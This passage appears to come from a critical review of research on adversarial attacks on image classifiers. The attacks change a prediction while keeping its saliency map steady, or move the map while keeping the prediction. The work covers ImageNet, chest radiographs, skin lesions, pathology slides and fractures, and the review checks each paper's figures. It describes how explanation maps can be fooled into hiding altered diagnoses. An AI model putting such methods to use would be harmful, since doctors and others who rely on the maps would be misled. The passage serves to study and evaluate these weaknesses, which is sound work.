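Here ℓ_adv is the joint loss above and ℓ_map is the loss that MASK minimises. Solving this exactly would mean rerunning MASK after every change to the pixels, so the attack keeps a running estimate of the mask instead. In each round, it improves the estimate with a few gradient steps for the current image, then works out how the mask would change over the next few steps and adjusts the image so that those steps lead towards the target map. The estimate drifts away from the real mask over time, so every 50 rounds the attack runs MASK and replaces the estimate with its output.

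All this makes MASK slow to attack. Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted*, later timed ADV² on ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier. Attacking one image took about 9 seconds for RTS, 15 for CAM, 33 for gradient maps and 189 for MASK.

### What happened on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues attacked two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, which classify about 77% and 78% of ImageNet images correctly. For each network, they drew 1,000 validation images at random from those it classified correctly and assigned each a random wrong class. For comparison, they ran an ordinary attack that ignored the map.

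ADV² produced the chosen wrong label for every image in six of the eight combinations of network and saliency generator. In the other two, both with MASK, it succeeded on 98% of images for ResNet-50 and 96% for DenseNet-169. The average probability of the wrong class was at least 0.98 in all eight combinations. The ordinary attack succeeded 100% of the time, so preserving the map barely reduced the attacker's success at changing the label.

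The next table gives the average L1 distance between the clean and attacked maps. A distance of 0.10 means that the pixel scores differ by an average of a tenth of the full range.

| Saliency generator | ResNet-50, ordinary attack | ResNet-50, ADV² | DenseNet-169, ordinary attack | DenseNet-169, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
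| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues write that ADV² lowers the distance by more than 60% for every saliency generator. Their rounded figures match this claim except for gradient maps on DenseNet-169, where the reduction is about 55%. The reduction for RTS is over 90% on both networks.

The IoU with the clean map was above 0.5, the paper's threshold for plausibility, in every case, and above 0.9 for RTS. On ResNet-50, ADV² raised it from 0.21 to 0.65 for MASK and from 0.29 to 0.93 for RTS. If the highlighted regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.21 means they share about 35% of their pixels, 0.65 means 79%, and 0.93 means 96%. So the MASK maps recognisably resemble the clean ones but are far from identical, while the RTS maps are nearly the same as the clean ones.

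The attack on Grad-CAM also worked every time and reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.07. A version that shifts pixels slightly sideways instead of changing their colours gave similar results, although it was less effective against MASK than against the other three methods. The attack worked on skin-lesion images too. Zhang and colleagues also adapted it to evade a standard detector of altered inputs, with little effect on the maps.

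These figures are averages, which can hide failures on individual images. Zhang and colleagues based their claim that people can't tell the maps apart on their own judgement of sample images.

### Why the gradient map was the hardest to preserve

Of the four generators, gradient maps had the lowest IoU under ADV². Zhang and colleagues argue that the two goals of the attack conflict most directly there. To change the label, the search exploits the predictor's gradient, and the gradient is also what the map displays. It is hard to drive up the probability of a new class while leaving the pattern of gradients intact. (They support this with a bound on integrated gradients that links the change in prediction to the change in map.)

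In the linear example, the gradient map stayed identical when the label flipped because the predictor had one score for both labels. If "dog" and "cat" each have their own linear score, the gradient map of each score is a fixed list of weights that no change to the image can alter. If the two lists differ, the attacker can never make the displayed "cat" map look like the "dog" map. The attack on a deep network is possible only because the network's gradients vary from one image to the next.

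I would put less weight on the ranking than on the argument, however, since the ranking depends on the measure.

By L1 distance, ADV² left gradient maps closer to the originals (0.04 and 0.05) than it left MASK maps (0.09). Gradient maps are mostly dark with scattered bright dots, so the average difference between any two of them is small. IoU penalizes small shifts much more for dots than for large blobs, because a dot that moves by one pixel no longer overlaps its old position, while a large blob still overlaps almost completely. In the control by Ghorbani and colleagues, random noise at about this budget displaced most of the brightest pixels, so some of the apparent resistance to ADV² may be movement that random noise would also cause.

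### A rerun, with the changes confined to edges

Abdukhamidov and colleagues modified ADV² to make the altered image harder to spot. Their version, *AdvEdge*, uses a standard filter to measure how strongly each pixel belongs to an edge, and multiplies each step of the search by that strength. The changes therefore fall mostly along outlines, and smooth areas such as sky change little. A stricter version, *AdvEdge+*, changes only pixels whose edge strength is above 0.1.

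They tested both versions on the same two networks and four saliency generators, using 1,000 correctly classified images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set with the same classes. With the standard search, every attack changed the label of every image. The edge versions also altered the images less than ADV² did, as measured by SSIM.

Because they reran ADV² for comparison, their paper also serves as a check on the original results. These are the L1 distances for ResNet-50:

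| Saliency generator | ADV², original paper | ADV², rerun | AdvEdge | AdvEdge+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 0.074 |
| CAM | 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| MASK | 0.09 | 0.545 | 0.529 | 0.482 |
| RTS | 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.097 | 0.097 |

Confining the changes to edges improves the maps only slightly. The original ADV² figures and the rerun differ by much more, especially for MASK, where the distance is six times as great in the rerun. The wrong labels also had lower average probabilities in the rerun, at 0.55 for CAM and 0.54 for MASK, compared with at least 0.99 in the original.

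Abdukhamidov and colleagues also measured how an attack on one saliency generator affects the maps of the others. In the rerun of ADV², CAM maps were much better preserved when the attack targeted CAM (a distance of 0.063) than when it targeted another generator (about 0.25 or more). The special treatment of MASK and RTS showed no such benefit. MASK maps were preserved no better by an attack on MASK (0.545) than by one on CAM (0.523), and RTS maps were preserved no better by an attack on RTS (0.098) than by one on gradient maps (0.092).

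A shorter search may explain the difference. Abdukhamidov and colleagues report 300 rounds, whereas Zhang and colleagues list 800 to 1,200, and their warm-up alone could take 400. The two papers may also scale their maps differently. The rerun confirms that ADV² changes labels and preserves CAM maps, but it doesn't confirm the strong results for MASK and RTS.

The attacks also failed on some images. Abdukhamidov and colleagues found that these tended to have a clean map scattered across the whole picture, or to lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change could move the map to another object.

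### Patches that Grad-CAM doesn't highlight

When an attacker changes every pixel slightly, nobody can be certain which part of the image caused the new label, and therefore which part the map should mark. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, avoided this problem with *adversarial patches*. A patch is a small square that the attacker can fill with any pixels, however conspicuous, while leaving the rest of the image untouched. If adding the patch changes the label from "French bulldog" to "soccer ball", the cause must be inside the patch.

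Their patch measured 64 by 64 pixels, about 8.2% of the image, and sat in a corner, away from the main object. The loss has one term for the wrong class and another for the share of the Grad-CAM map that falls inside the patch:

$$\min_z \; \ell_{ce}(\tilde{x}; t) + \lambda \sum_{(i,j) \in \text{patch}} \hat{G}^t_{ij}(\tilde{x})$$

Here *z* is the content of the patch, *x̃* is the image with the patch on it, ℓ_ce is the same kind of prediction loss as in ADV², and *Ĝ^t* is the map for the wrong class, scaled to sum to 1. This attack is designed only to keep the map away from the patch, not to reproduce the clean map as in ADV².

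They tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the classifier VGG-19. An ordinary patch drew 76.3% of the map's total, so anyone looking at the map would have found it easily. The hidden patch drew 6.8%, less than the 8.2% that an evenly spread map would give it. But hiding the patch reduced the share of images that received the chosen wrong label from 99.98% to 77.9%. The reduction was smaller on two other networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, where the hidden patch drew 8.2% and 5.3% of the map's total and still produced the chosen label more than 90% of the time.

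Training a network to produce better maps didn't help. Subramanya and colleagues attacked GAIN, a model whose training included outlines of the objects its maps should cover. The patch's share of the map fell from 37.9% to 3.2%, without making the attack less successful at changing the label.

They also checked the GAIN patches with a method that slides a small black box across the image and records how far the score falls at each position. The patch's share fell from 80.4% to 31.6%, although the attack had never used this method. They count this as successful concealment, but 31.6% is still almost four times the patch's share of the area, so a careful viewer might well notice the patch.

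Grad-CAM can miss a patch that wasn't designed to be hidden. Subramanya and colleagues trained one ordinary patch for each of 20 classes to work on any image. For most classes, the bulk of the map fell on the patch, but the share was 0.0% for the "bus" patch and 1.1% for the "plant" patch. Both patches produced their labels more than 90% of the time.

One likely reason is that Grad-CAM works on the coarse grid of the last convolutional layer and treats each cell as describing the part of the image beneath it, even though the cell receives information from a much wider area. A patch in the corner can activate cells well outside the corner, and the map will mark those cells instead. In that case, Grad-CAM correctly identifies the cells that raised the score, but a viewer who reads the heat map as a guide to the pixels will look in the wrong place.

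### Do ordinary attacks move the map at all?

ADV² is impressive only if an attack that ignores the saliency map would have changed it. Such attacks did change the map in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Nur and Sadat (2024) seem to have found the opposite in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*. Their attacks cut a classifier's accuracy from 89.94% to 45.50% but hardly changed their scores for the maps.

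The experiment used 189 ImageNet photographs of animals and the classifier EfficientNetV2B0. One attack took a single step and the other took ten. Both had a budget of 2.5% of the pixel range, and any wrong label counted as a success. The maps came from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for many altered copies of the image. Only the top 15% of pixels in each map were kept. Under the stronger attack, the average IoU fell from 34.66% to 32.75% for Grad-CAM, from 19.83% to 19.46% for SmoothGrad and from 24.78% to 24.63% for LIME.

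However, these scores measure how well each map overlaps an outline of the animal drawn by a separate segmentation model, not how well the attacked map overlaps the clean one. Suppose a dog covers 20 squares of a grid. One map marks ten squares at the head, and another marks the other ten at the tail. Both have an IoU of 0.5 with the dog, but their IoU with each other is 0. A map could therefore move a long way across the animal without changing the score.

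The averages also appear to include images on which the attack failed. Of the 189 images, the classifier labelled 170 correctly before the stronger attack and 86 after it. Even if the whole drop in the Grad-CAM score came from the 84 images that make up the difference, it would average only about 4 points per image, so including the failed attacks can't explain much. The choice of wrong label may matter more. An attacker who accepts any wrong label will often get a similar animal, and the map for one species of shark probably marks much the same pixels as the map for another. Zhang and colleagues chose their wrong classes at random from all 1,000, so most were unrelated to the picture.

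Nur and Sadat conclude that their scores may not be sensitive enough to reveal an attack, which is the safer reading. In their study, the maps stayed on the animal about as well as before, but they could still have changed a lot.

The result also depends on which class the map explains. Subramanya and colleagues ran an ordinary attack on 5,000 images and compared the Grad-CAM maps for the original class before and after the attack. The two maps overlapped by 77%, and the share of images in which the map failed to locate the object rose only from 66.7% to 67.7%. The network still had a sensible map for "dog" after it stopped predicting "dog", but a system that displays only the map for the predicted class would not show it.

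*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* proposes a measure that takes both classes into account. It compares the "dog" map with the "dog" map and the "cat" map with the "cat" map, and averages the two changes:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( \| m_{dog}(x) - m_{dog}(x') \|_1 + \| m_{cat}(x) - m_{cat}(x') \|_1 \right)$$

CAM shows why an attacker can't keep this measure small. The entries of a CAM map add up to the logit, apart from a constant. If the logits are 10 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", they must change by a combined total of at least 7 for the prediction to become "cat". The two maps must then also change by at least 7 together, which makes *D* at least 3.5. This limit doesn't apply to ADV² because it compares the new "cat" map with the old "dog" map, and those can be identical. Computing *D* requires the clean image, which the user of an attacked system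 doesn't have, so the measure is more useful for training and testing a network than for screening the images it receives.

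## Chest radiographs and brain MRI: both attacks on the same medical models

The attacks on photographs mostly went in one direction at a time, and each team used its own networks and its own way of comparing maps. This makes it hard to tell whether a single model is open to both. Jiajin Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, ran both attacks on the same chest radiographs, with the same two networks and seven saliency generators. (Jiajin Zhang is not the Zhang who led the work on ADV².)

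Their paper appeared in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. The same six people had presented a preliminary version, *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps* (2022), at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing. The journal version adds experiments, a mathematical analysis and a test with two radiologists.

### The images, the networks and the maps

The radiographs come from CheXpert, a public collection of 223,648 images from 64,740 patients. Jiajin Zhang and colleagues kept the 191,229 frontal views. They divided 191,027 of these between training and validation in a ratio of 6 to 1, and tested on the other 202. The attack results come from those 202 images, although the abstract describes an evaluation "on 191,229 chest radiographs".

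The networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, give a separate probability for each of five findings:

- atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung
- cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart
- consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung
- edema, excess fluid in the lung tissue
- pleural effusion, fluid between the lung and the chest wall

The paper measures accuracy by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the finding higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Both networks averaged 0.88 over the five findings.

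Five of the seven saliency generators also appear in the work on photographs: plain gradients, gradient × input, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. *Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map, which adds fine detail to the coarse Grad-CAM map. *XRAI* divides the image into regions and ranks them by their integrated gradients, so its maps highlight whole regions instead of scattered pixels.

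A second set of experiments used 7,022 brain MR images and a ResNet-50 that classifies them by tumour type. The main text reports only that both attacks led to similar conclusions, and the figures are in a supplement. The medical evidence in the main text therefore comes mostly from the radiographs.

### Prediction-saliency correlation

Jiajin Zhang and colleagues say a saliency map should change when the prediction changes substantially (*sensitivity*) and stay the same when the prediction does (*robustness*). A map-preserving attack tests sensitivity, and a map-changing attack tests robustness.

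They measure both with one number, the *prediction-saliency correlation* or PSC. For each test image *i*, let *a_i* be the amount by which the prediction changed and *b_i* the amount by which the map changed. PSC is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists:

$$PSC = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \; \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and they count anything above 0.5 as a high correlation. Both amounts are *Jensen–Shannon divergences*, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are:

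$$JSD(P, Q) = H\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2} H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2} H(Q)$$

*H* is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In one of the paper's examples, an attack lowers the probability of atelectasis from 67.1% to 2%. With "present" and "absent" as the two outcomes, the divergence is 0.40. A drop from 67.1% to 60% would give only 0.004.

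Suppose four altered images change a prediction by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and three imaginary saliency generators respond as follows:

| Altered image | Change in prediction | Change in map, A | Change in map, B | Change in map, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.0040 |
| PSC | | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

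For A, the top of the fraction is 0.045 and the bottom is √(0.05 × 0.045), or about 0.047, which gives 0.95. B produces the same four map changes in a different order, and its result is only 0.32.

C's maps change a hundredth as much as A's, far too little for anyone to see, but C has the same PSC because correlation ignores scale. A high PSC therefore doesn't show that a map changes visibly when the prediction changes.

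PSC also ignores the overall strength of a map. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares distributions, so each map is first scaled to add up to 1. But for some saliency generators, the total reflects the prediction. When the probability of atelectasis falls from 67.1% to 2%, the logit falls by about 4.6, and by completeness the sum of that logit's integrated gradients must fall by the same amount. If the whole map dims evenly, PSC records no change. A radiologist would probably see no change either, since display software usually stretches each map over the full colour range. So PSC may fairly measure what the viewer sees, but it understates how much the raw scores respond.

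### Reversing the diagnosis under a steady map

For the map-preserving test, Jiajin Zhang and colleagues altered each radiograph to reverse the prediction for one finding, from present to absent or the other way round, while the search held the map in place. These are the averages over the five findings, with ResNet-152 first and DenseNet-121 second in each cell:

| Saliency generator | AUC after the attack | SSIM with the original map | PSC |
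|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.21 / 0.25 |
| Gradient × input | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.23 / 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.04 / 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.13 / 0.02 |
| XRAI | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.87 / 0.78 | 0.12 / 0.26 |

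An AUC near 0 is much worse than guessing. The model now scores almost every image without the finding above almost every image with it. Reversing the original ranking would only have lowered the AUC to 1 − 0.88 = 0.12, so the attack seems to have pushed images away from their true labels, including those the network had already got wrong.

The predictions clearly collapsed. It is harder to judge how well the maps were preserved, because an SSIM of 0.76 means little without a score for two clearly different maps. The map-changing test provides a rough baseline. In that test, the attack moves the importance into a corner of the image, and the new maps still have an SSIM of between 0.32 and 0.54 with the originals, probably in part because both are dark over much of their area. Compared with this baseline, the map-preserving attack preserved the Grad-CAM maps on ResNet-152 very well (0.86,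 against 0.32 for a relocated map). The result for Gradient × input on the same network is less convincing (0.79 against 0.54).

The results tables also lack the control that made ADV² persuasive, an ordinary attack that ignores the saliency map. Without it, we can't tell how much of the similarity comes from targeting the map.

There is reason to suspect that a good deal would have been. On photographs, the attacker had to match the maps of two different classes. Here each finding has its own output, so the attacker only needs to keep the "atelectasis" map similar to the original. This setup is much closer to a linear classifier with a single score, whose gradient map never changes.

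This also makes it less clear that the unchanged map is wrong. If a gradient map shows which pixels would raise or lower the atelectasis score, the same pixels may matter just as much at 2% as at 67%. The map misleads only a viewer who takes a bright region to mean that the model detected atelectasis there. A system that shows maps only for the findings it reports would show none at 2%. For such a system, the reverse attack seems more dangerous, because it makes the model report a disease in a healthy patient and display a map for it. The averages combine both directions of attack.

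PSC adds little to this. Integrated gradients produced about equally stable maps on the two networks (0.84 and 0.88), and the AUC fell sharply on both, but its PSC was 0.04 on the first network and 0.25 on the second. SmoothGrad's PSC was 0.13 on the first and 0.02 on the second. Someone choosing a saliency generator by PSC would therefore choose a different one for each network.

Chance accounts for some of this. The abstract gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.38 for the best PSC, 0.25, and that is what the standard formula yields for a sample of 202. (For 191,229 images, the interval would be less than 0.01 wide.)

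### Moving the map into a corner

The map-changing test pulls every map towards one fixed pattern, a square in the top right corner, and penalises changes in the prediction. The AUC stayed at 0.88 in all 14 combinations of network and saliency generator. The other averages are again for ResNet-152 first and DenseNet-121 second:

| Saliency generator | SSIM with the original map | SSIM with the corner square | PSC |
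|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.04 / 0.13 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.74 / 0.89 | 0.06 / 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.06 / 0.12 |
| XRAI | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.04 / 0.09 |

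Using a bright square in one corner as the target map fills a gap left by Dombrowski and colleagues, who took nearly all their false maps from other photographs. No chest radiograph is likely to produce such a map, yet six of the seven saliency generators reproduced it with an SSIM of 0.74 or more. Grad-CAM scored lowest, at 0.65, but its grid is too coarse to show a sharp edge, so the lower score may reflect the target's shape more than any resistance to the attack.

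A radiologist would think the square in the corner was a software fault, because it lies largely or wholly outside the lungs. The experiment shows how much control the attacker has over the map, but testing whether the attack could deceive a doctor would require a false target that a doctor might believe, such as the same region of the opposite lung.

A constant AUC does not guarantee constant predictions, because AUC depends only on how the images rank. Halving every probability would leave it unchanged. However, the search penalises such changes, and in the paper's example, the probability of atelectasis stays close to the original 58.1% for all seven saliency generators.

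The PSC figures in this test are close to meaningless. If an attack leaves every prediction unchanged, all the *a_i* are zero and the formula gives 0/0. If the predictions change slightly, PSC measures whether those tiny changes happen to correlate with the changes in the maps. Any successful attack of this kind would probably produce a PSC near zero, whether the saliency generator is good or bad. The two SSIM columns are enough to support the finding on their own.

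The article's text contains several slips, some of which conflict with its tables, but none affects the main result. The abstract gives the highest PSC as 0.25 in the first test and 0.12 in the second, while the tables contain 0.26 and 0.13. The results section reports that the AUC fell "from 0.88 to 0.01", which is the most extreme of 14 values. It also gives 0.51 as the highest SSIM between relocated maps and the originals, although gradient × input has 0.54 and 0.53. The end of the abstract mentions two datasets of chest radiographs, but one consists of brain scans.

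### A vendor's prototype

All of that assumes white-box access. Jiajin Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without seeing its architecture or weights. They altered radiographs to fool three of their own models, then fed the same images to the prototype, which produced its own predictions and maps. Their models and the prototype had four findings in common, all except edema.

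The prototype's average AUC fell by 8.6%, a statistically significant drop, but the SSIM between its maps before and after the attack was above 0.88 for every finding. The abstract concludes that the maps "could be irrelevant to the model output".

These averages don't support that. The AUC fell by 8.6%, whereas the white-box attacks drove it almost to zero, which suggests that the prototype's predictions barely moved for many of the images. A perfectly faithful saliency generator would not change the maps for those images either. If the attack changed the prediction on one image in ten and the maps of the other nine kept an SSIM of 0.98, the average would be above 0.88 even with the tenth map changed beyond recognition. To support the claim, the paper would have to report the similarity for only the images whose predictions changed a lot. It shows four such examples, where the probabilities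 vary widely and the maps change only slightly. They establish that this can happen in the prototype, but not how often.

The article does not report how random noise of the same size affects the prototype's AUC, which would be a useful control. It also reports no PSC for the prototype.

The discussion goes beyond the experiment in two ways. It says that the prototype's maps may be neither relevant nor robust, though the results describe only the map-preserving test. It also extends the concern to "commercial AI systems trained with tremendous data", based on one research prototype.

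### Could radiologists see the changes?

An attack on a medical image is less concerning if a doctor can spot the alteration. Jiajin Zhang and colleagues therefore showed two radiologists 270 pairs of images, each with an original and its altered copy in random order, and asked them to pick the altered one. Of these, 120 came from the map-preserving test and 150 from the map-changing test. The radiologists had first practised on another 150 pairs with the altered image marked.

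The reader with 15 years of experience in chest imaging was right in 121 pairs (44.8%), and the reader with 2 years was right in 63 (23.3%). The paper concludes that the changes are difficult to spot, and suggests that readers may get better at spotting them with clinical experience.

Someone who flips a coin for each pair gets about 135 right, and 95% of the time the total falls between 119 and 151. The first reader's score of 121 is therefore consistent with guessing. The second reader's score of 63 is almost nine standard deviations below 135, which would practically never happen by chance.

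If both readers had to choose one image from every pair, the second reader chose the original 207 times out of 270. A person can only be wrong that consistently by seeing a difference between the images and mixing up which is which. That would mean the less experienced radiologist was the one who could tell them apart, and that the changes were visible. But it's odd that someone would mix them up after 150 marked examples, so an error in recording the answers is also possible.

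The other explanation is that the readers could answer "cannot tell" and the paper counted this as wrong. If the second reader gave that answer for 144 pairs and guessed on the other 126, they would get about 63 right. The article doesn't mention such an option, only that the radiologists had to identify the altered image in each pair.

The results don't support the claim about experience. If the readers had to choose an answer, the claim gets the results backwards, and if they could abstain, the gap may only mean that one reader was more willing to guess. Two readers are also too few to settle the question, and these two weren't independent, since their initials match those of two of the paper's authors.

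There is still modest support for the claim that the changes are hard to see, because one reader did no better than chance even with the original alongside for comparison. The task would be harder in a hospital, where there would be no original. The individual answers, or even a count of abstentions, would probably explain the figure of 63.

### Attacks and ordinary use

Jiajin Zhang and colleagues define robustness as a map's stability when someone transforms the image at random without affecting its content, but they test it with changes optimised to break the map, which measures a different property. A low prediction–saliency correlation (PSC) under attack shows that a search could find changes that separate the map from the prediction. Routine radiology doesn't involve such a search, so a low PSC is little evidence of whether the two change together as patients, scanners and exposures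 vary. Zhang and colleagues name such variation as a subject for future work. *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023), an entry in an online catalogue of the Radiological Society of North America, recommends the measure for research and notes that nobody has established whether the results generalise beyond these datasets and models.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues compared an adversarial attack with image faults that occur in practice. They trained eight networks on skin images, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They ran a top-k attack, with a budget of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, on 100 images for each saliency generator. For the practical faults, they tested lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle, a grainy noise. On the chest X-rays, the attack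 reduced the SSIM of gradient maps to 0.31 for ResNet-50 and 0.32 for DenseNet-121, so the finding that attacks can change saliency maps doesn't depend on one team's code or one collection of radiographs.

Their main comparison with ordinary faults uses the skin images. These are the SSIM scores between the clean and altered maps for two saliency generators, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the activations differently:

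| Network and saliency generator | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM++ | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50, SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| DenseNet-121, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

For Grad-CAM++, only the attack clearly separated the maps from the predictions. Lowering the contrast barely changed the maps or the networks' accuracy. JPEG compression and speckle changed the maps more, but they also cut accuracy from about 0.91 to between 0.73 and 0.77. Because many predictions changed along with the maps, these results are not evidence of separation.

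Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the most robust choice for convolutional networks. However, its scores hardly depend on what was done to the image. A likely reason is that SmoothGrad adds its own random noise, so two runs on the same image already give different maps. A score of about 0.6 may simply be the usual similarity between two such runs. Comparing two runs on an unaltered image would show whether the attack had any effect.

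Ordinary faults can evidently separate some saliency maps from their predictions without an attacker. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, lower contrast left the accuracy at 0.93 but reduced the SSIM of Grad-CAM maps to 0.60, compared with 0.92 for ResNet-50. The size of the effect depends on the network as well as the saliency generator.

PSC could measure whether saliency maps change most in the patients whose predictions change most, if the differences between images came from clinical care instead of an optimiser. One might compare radiographs of the same patients before and after treatment for a pleural effusion, since the model's predicted probability of effusion should fall by different amounts in different patients. A correlation would suit this test better than it suits either attack, because both the predictions and the maps could vary.

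## Skin lesions, pathology slides and fractures, and what a wrong map does to clinicians

Work on skin lesions and breast tissue roughly provides the comparison missing from the radiograph study. One team changed the diagnosis while keeping the saliency map the same, and another did not try to preserve the map.

### Skin lesions and breast tissue

In the ADV² paper, Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on a task from the 2018 ISIC challenge, a public competition in which models sort images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Their target was a competition-winning, ResNet-based model with a weighted accuracy of 82.27% on held-out images. They assumed white-box access, as they did for photographs. That assumption is less far-fetched than usual for this model because its code is public.

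The attacked maps had an IoU above 0.62 with the originals for all four saliency generators. Zhang and colleagues also say the sample maps look the same to the eye. They don't report in the main text how often the diagnosis changed, but the attack succeeded on at least 96% of ImageNet images, and skin lesions are probably not much harder to attack.

Skin lesions may be an easy case for this attack. A lesion is often surrounded by plain skin, so the saliency maps for "melanoma" and for a harmless mole probably mark much the same spot. An attacker who changes one diagnosis to the other would then have less to correct in the map than one who changes a prediction from "dog" to "fire engine".

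Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, attacked only the prediction. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise tumour cells in small patches of breast tissue, using 1,157 patches with at least five tumour cells and 878 with none. The model reached an accuracy of 89% and an AUC of 0.96, and its gradient maps for unaltered patches highlighted the tumour cells.

Their attack used projected gradient descent to raise the model's error on the true label, and its objective had no term for the saliency map. It succeeded on every image, even with a budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, which they describe as the smallest change that alters a pixel value. In their examples, importance visibly shifted away from the tumour cells when the attack made the model miss a tumour, and towards the healthy cells when it made the model classify healthy tissue as tumour. They show these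 shifts in pictures but don't measure them.

The two results are compatible because only ADV² penalises changes in the map. The tissue maps changed with the prediction, as faithful maps should.

In the photographs, the map may change simply because it now explains a different class. The tissue model has only two classes, whose probabilities add up to 1, so whatever a pixel adds to the probability of "tumour" it takes from that of "no tumour". The two gradients therefore have the same size at every pixel, and a map of absolute values is identical for both classes. If Foote and colleagues differentiated the probability, the attack must have changed which pixels the model responds to. If they differentiated the logits, which needn't add up to a fixed total, the switch between classes could still explain some of the change. The paper doesn't specify which they used.

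Foote and colleagues also checked whether the attack would mislead a person. They gave a pathologist 20 patches with tumour cells and the altered copies that the model had misclassified, in two sets. The pathologist found tumour in 17 and 18 of the originals and in 18 and 18 of the altered copies, so the attack that defeated the model made no difference to the human reading. (Every patch contained tumour cells, so someone who always answered "tumour" would have scored 20 out of 20. The test can show that the pathologist kept finding tumours, but not how well they told the two kinds of tissue apart.)

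### Fractures and where surgeons look

In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) also attacked only the prediction, using X-rays with and without bone fractures. They took five ImageNet networks designed to resist attacks and one ordinary ResNet, and retrained only the final layer of each on 9,246 X-rays. The attack had a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

Najafi and colleagues assessed the saliency maps separately, apparently using maps of unaltered images. Orthopaedic surgeons marked the places that mattered for the diagnosis on 69 images, and the researchers counted how many of the marked points fell within the top 5% of each map.

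| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Marked points found, integrated gradients | Marked points found, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.2% | 87.0% | 29.1% | 31.7% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 82.2% | 23.2% | 26.0% |
| NIG | 97.6% | 79.5% | 20.6% | 20.9% |
| Revisiting | 99.0% | 78.9% | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| Light | 98.6% | 69.4% | 9.8% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary ResNet | 93.5% | 0% | 3.6% | 10.4% |

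A map with its top 5% scattered at random over the picture would cover about 5% of the marked points. Integrated gradients for the ordinary network covered fewer, although the network classified more than nine in ten images correctly. The top 15% of the map covered 10.6% of the points, also below chance. At least part of the failure seems to lie with the saliency generator, because the plain gradient map for the same network covered twice as many points as expected by chance. Perhaps the network also relies on something other than the fracture, such as a cast.

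Najafi and colleagues conclude that networks which resist attacks produce maps closer to what surgeons look at. The ordinary network came last on every measure in the table. Among the other five, the ranking under attack doesn't closely match the ranking of the maps. "Revisiting" was only fourth under attack, yet its gradient maps found the most marked points. The networks also differ in design, so something other than resistance to attacks could explain why the ordinary network did worst.

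The test set has 506 images, about half with fractures, but after removing rotated and duplicated images, the team had only 69 distinct fracture images to give the surgeons.

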